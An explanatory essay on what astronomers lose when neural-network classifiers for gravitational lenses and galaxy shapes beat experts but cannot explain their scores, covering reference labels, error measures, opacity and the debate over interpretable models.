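# What is lost when a classifier outperforms experts but cannot be questioned about its reasoning

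## What expert labels, accuracy and opacity mean

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of several classes, often by giving it a score between 0 and 1. Astronomers rely on classifiers because modern telescopes photograph far more galaxies than people could look at, and on some tasks the best classifiers now match or beat astronomers. Most are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts. A person can have access to every weight and still be unable to say why a particular galaxy got a particular score. Astronomers, computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what is lost when the scores are good but nobody can explain them.

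*The Strong Lensing Discovery Engine C* (Lines, Collett and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical case from a search of 1,086,554 images taken by the European space telescope Euclid. The search was for strong gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs, rings or several images. The best network, Zoobot, ranked one image 92nd, with a score of at least 0.999, but experts saw no lens in it. In many of Zoobot's errors, one can see which elongated galaxy was mistaken for an arc, but in this image the elongated galaxy and its neighbour do not share a centre. Lines and colleagues infer that the network has not necessarily learned how a lens and its arcs relate physically. That is a guess about what Zoobot does not use, and it leaves open what it does use. One could ask a colleague who made the same error what she took for an arc, but Zoobot outputs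 only a score.

Similar puzzles appear in *Finding high-redshift strong lenses in DES using convolutional neural networks* (2018), which sorts the false alarms of an earlier search by apparent cause and lists about 60% as "unclear". Networks can still improve while such errors remain unexplained. For the Euclid catalogue of November 2026, *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) A* (Lines, Holloway and colleagues, 2026) reports that for two of the top networks, experts called none of the 1000 highest-scoring objects non-lenses. The cut was much stricter this time (1000 out of 68 million), but the networks had also improved, partly because they were retrained on many more real lenses. That retraining did not require anyone to find out what had gone wrong in image 92.

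### How a network learns to score images

A network receives a picture as a grid of numbers, 100 by 100 in the Euclid search. A convolutional layer has small grids of weights, perhaps five by five, and slides each one across the picture. At every position it multiplies the weights by the brightness values beneath them and adds up the results, so the sum is large where the picture resembles the pattern in the weights. The sums form a new map, which might show where the edges are, and the next layer processes that map in the same way. After several such layers, a final layer combines the results into a score. The version of Zoobot used in the 2025 search has 15.6 million adjustable weights.

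Training starts from labelled images. The network scores a small batch of them, and a formula measures how wrong the scores are. A common choice, binary cross-entropy, assigns a loss of −log(s) to a lens with score s and −log(1 − s) to a non-lens with score s. The loss is about 0.1 for a lens scored at 0.9 and about 4.6 for a lens scored at 0.01. The program then uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would lower the total loss, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and moves on to the next batch. Nobody defines an arc for the network. The weights come to encode whatever pattern lowers the loss, which may be one that no astronomer would accept as a reason.

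Zoobot was trained twice, first on 92 million answers from Galaxy Zoo, an online project in which volunteers sort pictures of galaxies by shape. The main shapes are ellipticals (smooth ovals) and spirals (discs with arms), and others include rings and mergers (colliding galaxies). Spiral arms and rings complicate lens searches because they can look like lensed arcs. Lines and colleagues then retrained only Zoobot's last three layers to find lenses.

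There were too few real lenses for that second step. A strong lens forms only when two galaxies line up almost perfectly with the observer, which happens for fewer than one in a thousand observed galaxies. About 200 real Euclid lenses were available for training in 2025, but a deep network typically needs tens of thousands of examples. So the developers added simulated arcs to images of real galaxies and used those images as the examples of lenses.

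A network that had memorised its training images would score perfectly on them, so developers hold some labelled images back from training. For another network in the same search, they divided 40,000 images into 32,000 for training, 2000 for validation (checking the network while its settings can still change) and 6000 for the final test. They compared versions of Zoobot on 97 real lenses and 26,222 other Euclid images. Because those images helped them choose the best version, its score on them is slightly inflated, and the search itself was the harder test.

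### What the score is compared with

Accuracy is agreement with a reference answer. In this field, that answer may be an expert label, a crowd vote, the known truth in a simulation, or a later, better observation, and the meaning of a good score depends on which one is used.

For Euclid, about ten specialists grade each candidate A (a sure lens), B (probable), C (lens-like features with another possible explanation) or X (no lens). Holloway, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid Lens Identification Pipeline and Scientific Exploration (ECLIPSE) B*, call this grading "very subjective" and found some graders far more generous than others. In an earlier inspection, which *Euclid* (2024) describes, nineteen experts each picked out 106 objects on average for a second look, with a standard deviation of 100. The organisers discarded the choices of a twentieth expert, who had picked far more. The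 boundary between grades is also a convention. Holloway and colleagues convert grades to points from 3 down to 0 and average them. They first required an average of 2 for a provisional A but now require 2.5, so an object that averages 2.2 would now get a B instead of an A.

Expert labels are still useful. *The impact of human expert visual inspection on the discovery of strong gravitational lenses* (2023) reports a test in which experts gave very low scores to most of the known non-lenses. But a high score against expert labels shows only that a network reproduces a professional consensus. It cannot show that the network is better than the experts, because every disagreement counts against the network, even when the experts are wrong.

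Crowd votes come from many untrained volunteers instead of a few experts. Space Warps, the volunteer project that works on Euclid lenses, weights each vote by the volunteer's skill. Skill at recognising lenses is (1 + number right) / (2 + number seen), counted over training images whose answer is known, and skill at recognising non-lenses is calculated the same way. A volunteer who has got eight out of eight right in both classes has a skill of 0.9 in each. By Bayes' theorem, a "lens" vote from this volunteer multiplies the odds that the image shows a lens by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A newcomer has a skill of 0.5, so their vote leaves the odds unchanged. Each image starts with a lens probability of 0.0005, and four "lens" votes from volunteers with a skill of 0.9 raise it to about 0.77.

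The training images are simulated lenses and non-lenses that experts have labelled, so the crowd's verdict depends on two of the other reference answers, simulations and expert labels. Holloway and colleagues therefore treat the result as a score rather than a true probability. *Refining the strong lens sample with Space Warps crowd-sourced science* (2026) notes that researchers typically give more definite grades than volunteers, both for and against a lens. A crowd vote records how a picture looks to many people. That may be nearly all the truth there is about a galaxy's shape, but whether an object is a lens depends on whether gravity bent the light, regardless of how the picture looks.

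Researchers know which simulated images contain a lens because they put it there. Simulations also supply more examples when confirmed lenses are scarce. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Identification of gravitational lenses obscured by foreground light in the KiDS dataset*, had only a few hundred confirmed lenses from their survey and generated 18,000 complete artificial ones. To see which lenses are missed, Holloway and colleagues added simulated lenses to their inspection and found that the faint ones, and to a lesser degree the small ones, tended to be overlooked. Success on simulated lenses shows that a network can find the kinds of lens researchers know how to simulate, but the network may have learned the peculiarities of the simulation instead of the marks of a lens. Lines and colleagues (2025) called this a substantial risk.

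A later observation can settle whether a candidate is a lens. Definitive confirmation generally requires spectroscopy, which splits light into its colours, to show that the two galaxies lie at different distances. A computer model that reproduces the arcs is good supporting evidence, but *The COSMOS-Web Lens Survey (COWLS) I* (2025) warns that a successful fit is not enough to confirm a lens. Of the four reference answers, only a later observation can show that the experts and the network are both wrong. It is also the scarcest, with spectra for only a small fraction of the Euclid candidates.

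### Error rates

Suppose a test set holds four lenses, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30, and five non-lenses, with scores of 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Someone must choose the threshold above which an image counts as a lens. At a threshold of 0.6, three of the four lenses pass, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five non-lenses passes, a false positive rate of 20%. At 0.25, all four lenses pass, but so do two of the non-lenses.

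The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on a single threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUROC is easier to calculate as the share of all possible pairs of one lens and one non-lens in which the lens has the higher score. Here the lens scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

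When the target is rare, a classifier with good error rates can still produce a catalogue made up mostly of false positives. Liu and colleagues measured a true positive rate of 71.5% and a false positive rate of 4.5% on real images, at a threshold of 0.6. At those rates, if a million galaxies included a thousand lenses, the network would pass 715 lenses and roughly 45,000 ordinary galaxies, so fewer than 2% of the objects it selected would be lenses. People therefore still inspect the candidates. After running their method on 638,398 galaxies, Liu and colleagues kept 88 candidates in their top class and 322 in the next. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it gives equal weight to the whole ranking. A team that can inspect only n images will miss a lens at rank n + 1 just as it will miss one a million places lower, so Lines and colleagues judged Zoobot by the lenses near the top of its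 list.

Here, a model's capacity means how well it performs a task, by whichever of these measures suits the task. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for the range of functions a network could represent. That range generally grows with the number of weights, but a network that could represent a wide range of functions may still find no lenses.

### Opacity

A model is opaque when people cannot say why it produces its outputs, even with full access to its code and weights. The idea comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. Paul Humphreys wrote in 2004 that in many simulations "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). The reason was that a computer takes more steps than anyone could check. Under the exact definition in Humphreys (2009), *The philosophical novelty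 of computer simulation methods*, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The definition does not specify which elements are relevant, and much of the argument over whether reliability is enough depends on that.

People write a simulation's equations and then lose track of the arithmetic, but nobody writes the rule a trained network follows. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel clarifies this difference by separating knowledge of the algorithm a program follows, of how its code carries the algorithm out, and of what happened on a particular run, with its hardware and data. Someone can lack any one of these while having the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics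 of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code won't reveal it. Cosmologists who compared two standard software packages found coding errors that all their users had missed.

Creel points out that people know how a deep network's learning algorithm works, but not how the algorithm it produces brings about the result. Someone who had the weights could in principle follow an image through thousands of artificial neurons and predict its score. But the trace would not show why the image counted as a lens, or how much each neuron contributed.

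Doboszewski and Elder summarise two finer distinctions. Anders Søgaard separates inference-opacity, where experts cannot say why an input leads to an output, from training-opacity, where they cannot say how the training data led to the weights. For image 92, inference-opacity means not knowing which part of the picture raised the score to 0.999, and training-opacity means not knowing which simulated lenses or Galaxy Zoo spirals made the weights respond that way. Florian Boge distinguishes how a network learns from what it has learned. Astronomers who don't know what a network has learned may be missing something about galaxies as well as about the network. If it sorts galaxies by a regularity they have never noticed, that regularity could be a real discovery or an accident of the simulations, and they may not be able to tell which from the score alone.

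Opacity in this sense is different from secrecy. Creel sets aside cases in which a company or government conceals a program, or in which the user lacks the training to follow it. She is concerned with programs that are opaque even to their skilled makers. Doboszewski and Elder mention COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It is proprietary, but its documentation suggests that it is not too complex to follow, so disclosing it would largely remove its opacity. Zoobot's code is already public, but reading it will not explain its output for image 92.

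A network that does well on 6000 held-out images will probably do about as well on the next 6000 from the same pool. Survey images come from a different pool, with real lenses instead of the simulated ones in the training set, and with odd arrangements of galaxies that no training set contained. How well the network does on them depends on whether the features it uses still correlate with lensing, and because the network is opaque, we don't know what those features are. Experts can still test it by labelling a sample of the new images. In 2025 they did this for Zoobot's top 1000, all with scores of at least 0.999, and judged about one in six to be a sure or probable lens. But this test requires experts who can recognise a lens, and their own grades vary on faint or ambiguous images. It is therefore unclear how far a high score on the cases experts have labelled justifies trusting the network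 on the rest.

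## Contests between classifiers and astronomers

Showing that a classifier outperforms experts requires reference labels more accurate than the experts' own. Suppose astronomers sorting images into lenses and non-lenses are right 90% of the time, a classifier is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1000 images, both are right on 855 (0.90 × 0.95) and both are wrong on 5 (0.10 × 0.05). Because there are only two classes, they also agree on the 5 images they both get wrong, so the classifier scores 86% against the expert labels. A program that copied every expert label would score 100%, while one that made no mistakes would score only 90%.

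The classifier is right in 95 of the 140 disagreements, but all 140 lower its score. A classifier that repeated all 100 of the experts' mistakes and made 140 more would also score 86%, though it would be right only 76% of the time. Something like this could happen, because a network trained on expert labels can learn the experts' regular mistakes along with their skill.

Crowd votes have the same weakness. In *Combining human and machine learning for morphological analysis of galaxy images*, Kuminski, George and colleagues (2014) trained a classifier on Galaxy Zoo answers to questions such as whether a galaxy has spiral arms. Each galaxy had a median of 44 votes, so they could repeat the test using only galaxies on which more than 50% of the volunteers agreed, then more than 60%, and so on up to 97%. Accuracy rose with the level of agreement until too few galaxies were left to train on. For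 the question of whether a galaxy is smooth, the number per class fell from 25,000 to 2,332. Cleaner labels probably explain part of the rise, but the filter also removed ambiguous galaxies from the test, which made it easier. The two effects can't be separated from the accuracy alone.

### Labels from a sharper image

Astronomers can get past this limit if they have better observations of the same objects. In *Automated Analysis of a Large-Scale Sky Survey* (1993), Fayyad, Weir and Djorgovski described SKICAT, a program for cataloguing about 3000 digitised photographic plates from a survey at Palomar Observatory in California. They expected the plates to show at least 50 million galaxies and 500 million stars, most of them too faint for an astronomer to tell apart by eye. For small patches of some plates, they also had images from an electronic detector on another telescope, which showed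 faint objects more sharply and with less noise.

Weir examined 1688 objects in the sharper images and labelled each one as a star, a star with fuzz, a galaxy or an artefact. The learning algorithms received his labels, but all their measurements of the objects came from the plates. The algorithms could therefore learn to distinguish faint galaxies from faint stars on a plate, even where an astronomer looking at the plate could not.

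SKICAT used decision trees, which classify an object through a sequence of tests on its measured properties, such as whether its area exceeds some value. The outcome of each test determines the next one, until a branch ends in a class. Each path through the tree is a rule that a person can read. Fayyad and colleagues trained on three plates and tested on a fourth, and the simplest tree algorithm was right 75.6% of the time. Their best method, RULER, grew many trees from random parts of the training data, dropped any condition that could easily have matched the classes by chance, and kept a small set of rules that still covered all the examples. With 45 rules, it was right 94.2% of the time.

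Much of this success depended on what the astronomers chose to measure. Two measurements compared each object with the point spread function, the blur that a telescope and the atmosphere give to a point of light. A star is effectively a point, so its image should match that blur, while a galaxy's image should be broader. Without these two measurements, the error rate of one tree algorithm rose from about 9% to over 20%. Other measurements, such as area and average brightness, varied from plate to plate, and accuracy on a new plate fell to 60–80%. Accuracy stayed in that range until the team found versions of these measurements that varied less.

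They also tried neural networks. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 95%, depending on the settings and the random starting weights, but usually fell between 76% and 84%. With enough restarts, a network could match the decision trees, but the team chose the trees, mainly because astronomers could understand them.

One object on a plate that SKICAT had not trained on looked like a galaxy to the eye. SKICAT classified it as a star, and the sharper image confirmed this. If experts had labelled the object from the plate, SKICAT's answer would have been counted as an error. However, Fayyad and colleagues compared SKICAT with astronomers only informally. At least two astronomers judged such objects too faint to classify reliably from the plates. The reference answers also came from one astronomer, Weir, who used the sharper images, so SKICAT did better than people could with the plates, but not better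 than Weir with the sharper images.

### Agreement between experts as the yardstick

Astronomers sort galaxies by shape using a human convention, so no later observation can show which class is right for a given galaxy. In *Galaxies, Human Eyes and Artificial Neural Networks* (1995), Lahav, Naim and colleagues therefore asked whether a network agrees with an expert as well as another expert does. Six astronomers independently classified 831 galaxies on a scale from −6 for compact ellipticals, through lenticulars (disc galaxies without spiral arms) and spirals, to 11 for irregular galaxies.

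The six experts all gave the same type to only 8 of the 831 galaxies. For one galaxy, NGC 3962, their answers ranged from −5, an elliptical, to 0, the border between lenticulars and spirals. Lahav and colleagues measured the disagreement between each pair of experts as the root-mean-square difference between their types, which averaged 1.8 and ranged from 1.3 to 2.1. Experts from the same "school" agreed more closely than others, which suggests that their agreement came partly from shared training. The two astronomers with the longest experience declined to classify many of the images, one of them more than 40%, because the images were saturated or of poor quality.

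The network was tiny by present standards. It took 13 measurements of each galaxy, such as its ellipticity and the relative brightness of its arms, and passed them through five neurons to produce a single output, the galaxy's type. Lahav and colleagues trained it separately on each expert's labels, using three-quarters of the galaxies, and tested it on the rest. The network differed from the individual experts by 1.9 to 2.3 types. When they trained and tested it on the experts' average answer, it differed from that average by 1.8 types. They concluded that a network can replicate an expert's classification about as well as another expert can.

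That conclusion is a little generous, because an average of several experts varies less than a single expert's opinion. Lahav and colleagues estimated each expert's scatter by assuming that the squared disagreement of a pair is the sum of the two experts' squared scatters. A disagreement of 1.8 then means a scatter of about 1.3 per expert, and an expert compared with the average of five colleagues should differ from it by about √(1.3² + 1.3²/5), or 1.4. The network differed by 1.8, which suggests that it was somewhat further from the consensus than a typical expert was. This was still a striking result for a network that used 13 measurements and five neurons. Like any score against expert labels, though, the comparison cannot show that a network outperforms the experts.

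### The lens finding challenge

Simulated images avoid that ceiling, because their answers do not come from experts. Metcalf, Meneghetti and colleagues (2018), in *The Strong Gravitational Lens Finding Challenge*, used them in two open contests between November 2016 and February 2017. Entrants could download 20,000 simulated training images with the answers. When they were ready, they received 100,000 new cases and had 48 hours to return a score between 0 and 1 for each. One contest used images that imitated Euclid's sharp pictures from space in a single colour band. The other imitated the ground-based Kilo-Degree Survey (KiDS), whose images are blurrier but have four bands.

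To make a lens, the organisers took a clump of dark matter from a simulation of the universe, added model galaxies to it and placed a Hubble telescope image of a real distant galaxy behind it. They then calculated how the clump would bend the distant galaxy's light. The non-lenses had no galaxy behind them. About half of the ground-based cases and about 40% of the space-based ones were lenses.

There were 24 entries, most of them convolutional networks. Two astronomers, Neal Jackson and Amit Tagore, entered both contests by looking at the images. They divided the 100,000 cases in each contest between them and sorted them into five grades, from no evidence of a lens to a certain lens. Viewing the images in grids, Jackson graded 5000 an hour and Tagore 2500, or about 0.7 and 1.4 seconds per image. The contests fairly tested whether people could do the job in the time allowed, but not what experts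 can do when several of them study each candidate.

Metcalf and colleagues ranked the entries by AUROC and by two measures that matter more in a real search. One is the share of lenses an entry ranks above its first false positive. The other is the share it finds with fewer than ten false positives.

| Entry | AUROC | Lenses found before the first false positive | Lenses found with fewer than ten false positives |
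|---|---|---|---|
| **Ground-based images** | | | |
| Carnegie Mellon network | 0.98 | 9% | 45% |
| Lausanne network | 0.97 | 7% | 11% |
| Manchester support vector machine | 0.93 | 22% | 35% |
| Two astronomers | 0.89 | 0% | 1% |
| **Space-based images** | | | |
| Lausanne network | 0.93 | 0% | 8% |
| Carnegie Mellon network | 0.92 | 22% | 29% |
| GAMOCLASS network | 0.92 | 7% | 36% |
| Two astronomers | 0.81 | 1% | 17% |
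| Manchester support vector machine | 0.81 | 3% | 8% |

Networks took the top five places by AUROC on the ground-based images and the top eight on the space-based ones. Scores were generally higher on the ground-based images, even though those were blurrier and noisier. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to colour, which helps distinguish a lensed arc from a piece of the nearer galaxy.

The Manchester entry led the ground-based ranking for lenses found before the first false positive. Its designers decided in advance what it would measure. They redrew each picture with distance from the centre along one axis and angle along the other, which turns a ring into a straight line. They then slid small striped patterns, called Gabor filters, across the redrawn picture. At a point (i, j) measured from its centre, a Gabor filter has the value

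G = B exp[−(i² + j²)/2σ²] cos[(2π/λ)(i cos θ + j sin θ)],

where λ is the spacing of the stripes, θ their direction and σ the size of the patch, while B sets the overall strength. A filter responds strongly where the picture has streaks of the same width and direction, so some of the filters pick out arcs that curve around the central galaxy. Summary statistics of the responses became the coordinates of a point for each image. A support vector machine then found the boundary that separates lenses from non-lenses with the widest margin. The boundary itself was complicated, but everything it depended on was a measurement that someone had chosen because of how lenses look.

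However, a single non-lens with a very high score can sharply lower the share of lenses found before the first false positive. This especially penalizes anyone who uses a few grades instead of a continuous score. If the astronomers graded even one non-lens as a certain lens, their share dropped to zero, however many true lenses they had put in the same grade. The measure is also unstable. When the Lausanne team later retrained its design and several variants on the challenge data (Schaefer, Geiger and colleagues, 2017, *Deep convolutional neural networks as strong gravitational lens detectors*), its best share rose from 7% to 50% on the ground-based images and from 0% to 32% on the space-based ones, although the AUROC barely changed. Averaging the scores of five networks helped most, presumably because all five rarely make the same extreme mistake.

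When entrants could make up to nine mistakes, the astronomers came third out of 14 on the space-based images, ahead of the network that had won by AUROC. They did far worse on the ground-based images because one of the two had decided to accept a certain arrangement as a double lens. It was not a lens, and it kept reappearing at different angles because the organisers had reused and rotated their simulated objects. That decision accounted for most of the observer's false positives among "certain" lenses, which made up 4.6%, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% otherwise. The observer could explain the rule, which made it easy to see which errors came from it and how to avoid them, whereas the networks' scores came without such an explanation.

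### Simulated galaxies and real ones

As a check on the simulations, the organisers of the ground-based contest used real central galaxies from KiDS photographs in 15% of the cases, adding a simulated arc if the case was to be a lens. Every method, including human inspection, did worse on these images. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the simulated galaxies differed from real ones in ways that made them easier to tell from lenses. Because the arcs were still simulated, the check did not test how the methods would perform on real lenses.

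One of the KiDS photographs seems to have already contained a real lens by chance. When the organisers added a simulated arc, they created a double ring, a rare arrangement in which one galaxy lenses two others at different distances. Only human inspection found it. One object can't establish a general rule, but it illustrates a difference that AUROC does not measure. A person who understands why one ring forms can recognise two without having practised on them, whereas a network may have learned a pattern that a second ring disrupts. Astronomers particularly want to find such rare systems, but missing one barely changes an average over 100,000 cases.

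The contest also contained too few of the galaxies that cause trouble in practice, such as ring galaxies, irregular galaxies, and merging galaxies with long tails of stars. Schaefer and colleagues found that deeper networks did no better than simpler ones on the challenge data, and suggested that the simulated lenses might be too simple for the extra depth to help. They called for tests with more spiral and ring galaxies.

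Metcalf and colleagues were surprised by how well the networks did compared with people. They noted that the networks could classify an image as a lens with high confidence when a human would have doubts, and that they relied on differences that are not obvious to a human. They warned that these differences might exist only in the simulated data. If so, the networks had beaten the astronomers at recognising the output of one simulation program. Metcalf and colleagues thought support vector machines might have an advantage, because a designer who picks the measurements by hand can try to leave out anything that looks like a product of the simulation, but nobody had yet shown this. They also proposed a future challenge without a training set, so that entrants could not fit their methods to the organisers' simulations.

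Because nobody could say which cue had led a network to a confident score, astronomers could not look for that cue in photographs of real lenses. They could only find out whether the networks' win would carry over by running them on real images and seeing what they selected. For real images, the reference answer is usually an expert label again. Networks have improved a great deal since 2017, but in November 2026 Lines and colleagues still judged that experts tell lenses from look-alikes more reliably than networks do.

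### False alarms when lenses are rare

About half of the challenge images showed lenses, compared with about one object in a thousand in the sky. Metcalf and colleagues give a formula for what this does to a catalogue, in terms of the false positive rate (FPR) and the true positive rate (TPR):

false positives / true positives ≈ (FPR / TPR) × (non-lenses / lenses).

If half of a test set is lenses, a classifier that accepts 90% of lenses and 1% of non-lenses raises one false alarm for every 90 lenses it finds. With 1000 non-lenses per lens, it raises about 11 false alarms for every lens it finds. To get down to one, it would have to accept fewer than one non-lens in a thousand. Raising the true positive rate hardly helps, because a classifier that found every lens but still accepted 1% of non-lenses would raise 10 false alarms per lens.

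The formula also shows why the last column of the table is more informative than the AUROC. The ground-based test had about 50,000 non-lenses, so ten false positives correspond to a rate of 0.0002. At roughly that rate, the Carnegie Mellon network found 45% of the lenses. The Lausanne network, with an almost identical AUROC, found 11%, and the astronomers found 1%. If these rates held in the real sky, the Carnegie Mellon network would produce about 0.4 false alarms for each lens found, the Lausanne network about 1.8, and the astronomers about 20.

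These figures assume that the rates measured on simulations hold for real images, and the KiDS images gave a reason to doubt that. The false positive rate is the more worrying of the two because it depends on a few unusual galaxies that look like lenses. If such galaxies made up even one in a thousand of the real population and a network accepted all of them, they would produce about one false alarm for every real lens in the sky. Tests on a simulation that left out these galaxies would not reveal the problem.

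In a sense, the entrants had tuned their methods to the wrong target, because the organisers had told them to optimise AUROC. The low percentages in the table also understate how well the methods did on detectable lenses, because the organisers counted a case as a lens even when its arc was extremely dim or the distant galaxy was hardly distorted. Among the brightest tenth of the space-based lenses, the Carnegie Mellon network found more than 75% before its first false positive.

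### How far experts agree with each other and with themselves

The challenge tested one or two people working at speed. Rojas, Collett and colleagues (2023) showed 1489 images to a much larger group in *The impact of human expert visual inspection on the discovery of strong gravitational lenses*, which gives a better idea of what expert inspection can do. The images came from the Dark Energy Survey, which uses a telescope in Chile, and included simulated lenses, confirmed lenses, known non-lenses and unlabelled galaxies. Each of the 55 people in the results, who ranged from professors to eight experienced volunteers, classified at least a quarter of the images as certainly a lens, probably a lens, probably not a lens or very unlikely to be a lens.

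To test whether people would give the same image the same answer twice, the organisers slipped in second copies of 105 images at random points. People repeated their answer in 73% of cases. In 25% they moved by one step, for example from probable to certain, and in about 2% they moved by two or three. The middle grades were the least stable. Even people who described themselves as confident repeated them only about three-fifths of the time.

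Differences between people were larger. Some found about 60% of the lenses with very few false alarms, while more pessimistic participants found half as many. Academic rank, years in the field and confidence did not predict who would do well. The result of a contest between a network and an expert therefore depends heavily on which expert takes part.

Averaging grades from several people helps. Rojas and colleagues converted the grades to scores between 0 and 1 and measured how far a small team's average typically falls from the whole group's. For borderline images, the typical error was 0.17 with two people, 0.12 with four and 0.07 with eight. They recommend that at least six people grade each image independently, without deferring to senior colleagues. The 2026 Euclid search used about ten graders per candidate and adjusted for each grader's optimism or pessimism by comparing their grades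 with the average of everyone else's. Holloway and colleagues would eventually like to replace these grades with probabilities calibrated on candidates that spectra have confirmed or ruled out as lenses.

But a larger team removes only the errors that differ from person to person. In the Dark Energy Survey images, almost nobody recognised lenses whose rings had a radius below about 1.2 arcseconds, because the blur merged the arcs with the central galaxy. The test included eleven small lenses that spectroscopy had already confirmed and that are clear in Hubble images, and the group mostly rejected them.

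A network from an earlier search gave some of those eleven lenses high scores. It also recognised about 1.6 times as many of the simulated lenses as the people did, mostly because it found more of the small ones. That comparison is biased towards the network, which had trained on images made in the same way. The confirmed lenses are better evidence, because later observation showed that the network was right and the experts were wrong. Across the whole set, the network's scores and the experts' scores were not strongly correlated, and Rojas and colleagues infer that the two probably respond to different features. Weak correlation does not prove this, because both could be using the same arcs but giving different weight to small or faint ones.

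High scores on the eleven lenses would mean little if the network gave high scores to everything. Rojas and colleagues also included 300 real images that the network had ranked at the top of the earlier search. The experts scored most of them at around 0.2 and only a few above 0.5. Lenses are so rare that most of the 300 are probably ordinary galaxies. But the experts had also rejected most of the eleven confirmed lenses, so their low scores don't rule out that some of the 300 are real lenses too small for anyone to see in those images.

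## Whether accuracy has to cost explainability

Most of the classifiers that beat the two astronomers in the lens finding challenge were neural networks, and many machine-learning researchers think a model usually has to be opaque to be that accurate. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*, the computer scientist Rich Caruana lists the most accurate models as deep networks, random forests (which combine the predictions of many decision trees) and boosted trees (which add trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the ones before). People can usually follow a small decision tree or a short list of rules, but these tend to be less accurate, as does logistic regression, which multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

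Researchers often chart the claimed trade-off between accuracy and explainability. DARPA, a US military research agency, published one such chart in 2016. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that it was not based on data and had no units on its axes. Huppenkothen, Ntampaka and colleagues (2023), in *Constructing Impactful Machine Learning Research for Astronomy*, print a similar chart of flexibility against interpretability, but they call its axes qualitative.

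A thought experiment presents the claim as a patient's choice between a human surgeon with a death rate of 15% and a robot that nobody can explain, with a death rate of 2%. On those terms the patient should take the robot. But the choice leaves out a robot with a 2% death rate whose workings people can follow. It also doesn't specify which patients the 2% is based on. If they were younger or healthier than this one, it would help to know what the robot relies on. And a death rate measures what happened to patients, whereas the accuracy of a diagnostic program measures only its outputs, which doctors may ignore or misread.

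van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, put a similar choice to 36 members of the British public, who spent five days on two citizens' juries. One system was less accurate than human experts but explained itself fully, another matched the experts and gave a partial explanation, and a deep-learning system beat the experts and explained nothing. For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 chose deep learning, and for kidney transplants 33 did. Only 8 chose it for criminal justice. The organisers had picked the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, whatever real systems can do, so the votes show what people would give up if they had to. *Data over dialogue* observes that a main argument for putting accuracy first in medical AI (*Data over dialogue*, 2025) likewise assumes an inherent trade-off.

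Training both kinds of model on the same data can show whether the missing option exists.

### Loans, arrests and power failures

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that the trade-off between accuracy and explainability is largely a myth when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as a person's age or income. One test was the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, for which the credit-scoring company FICO released about 10,000 applications for home-equity loans, each described by 23 measurements. Entrants had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on their payments within two years. According to Rudin, the organisers told them to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a model that people could read from start to finish, and won the FICO Recognition Award.

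*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model divides each measurement into intervals and assigns points to each interval. One measurement is an outside risk estimate, on which higher values are better. An applicant below 64 gets 1.799 points, one between 64 and 71 gets 1.017, and one at 81 or above gets −1.094. Training prevents the points from rising as the estimate improves, so a better estimate cannot count against an applicant.

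The measurements fall into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. For each group, the model adds up the points and converts the total into a probability of default. It then combines the ten probabilities, r₁ to r₁₀, into a final one:

r = σ(b + α₁r₁ + … + α₁₀r₁₀),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets b and the weights α. A loan officer can look up every number in the calculation. For one applicant with a predicted risk of 95.2%, late payments added 1.973 to the sum in brackets and length of credit history added 1.947, more than any other group.

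Chen and colleagues trained each model on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, ten times over. They tried the rival models on both the original measurements and the intervals.

| Model | Accuracy on original measurements | Accuracy on intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Readable ten-group model | – | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Single decision tree | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 70.9% | 73.2% |
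| Random forest | 67.9% | 69.7% |
| Neural network, two layers | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| Neural network, eight layers | 67.4% | 72.2% |

The readable model's lead over boosted trees is less than one percentage point, and results varied by about two points from one test to the next, so the result is best treated as a tie. The intervals helped every model, neural networks most, which suggests that preparing the data mattered more than the choice of model. The team designed the intervals for its own model and ran the comparison itself, but on the original measurements, too, boosted trees beat a single decision tree by only 0.7 points. The team's original entry, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), offers a reason: each of the 23 measurements already means something, and most algorithms do about equally well on such data.

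A readable model can even end up more accurate, because people can use it to find faults in the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The larger gains, which a contest on a fixed dataset wouldn't measure, came from reading the results, correcting the records and training again.

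Rudin's methods do trade accuracy for brevity, but they state the price. To find a short list of rules, one program minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule removes errors on at least 1% of the cases. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, the program returned three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Rudin reports that these rules have true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, so we can infer little about neural networks from this result.

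### Explaining the black box afterwards

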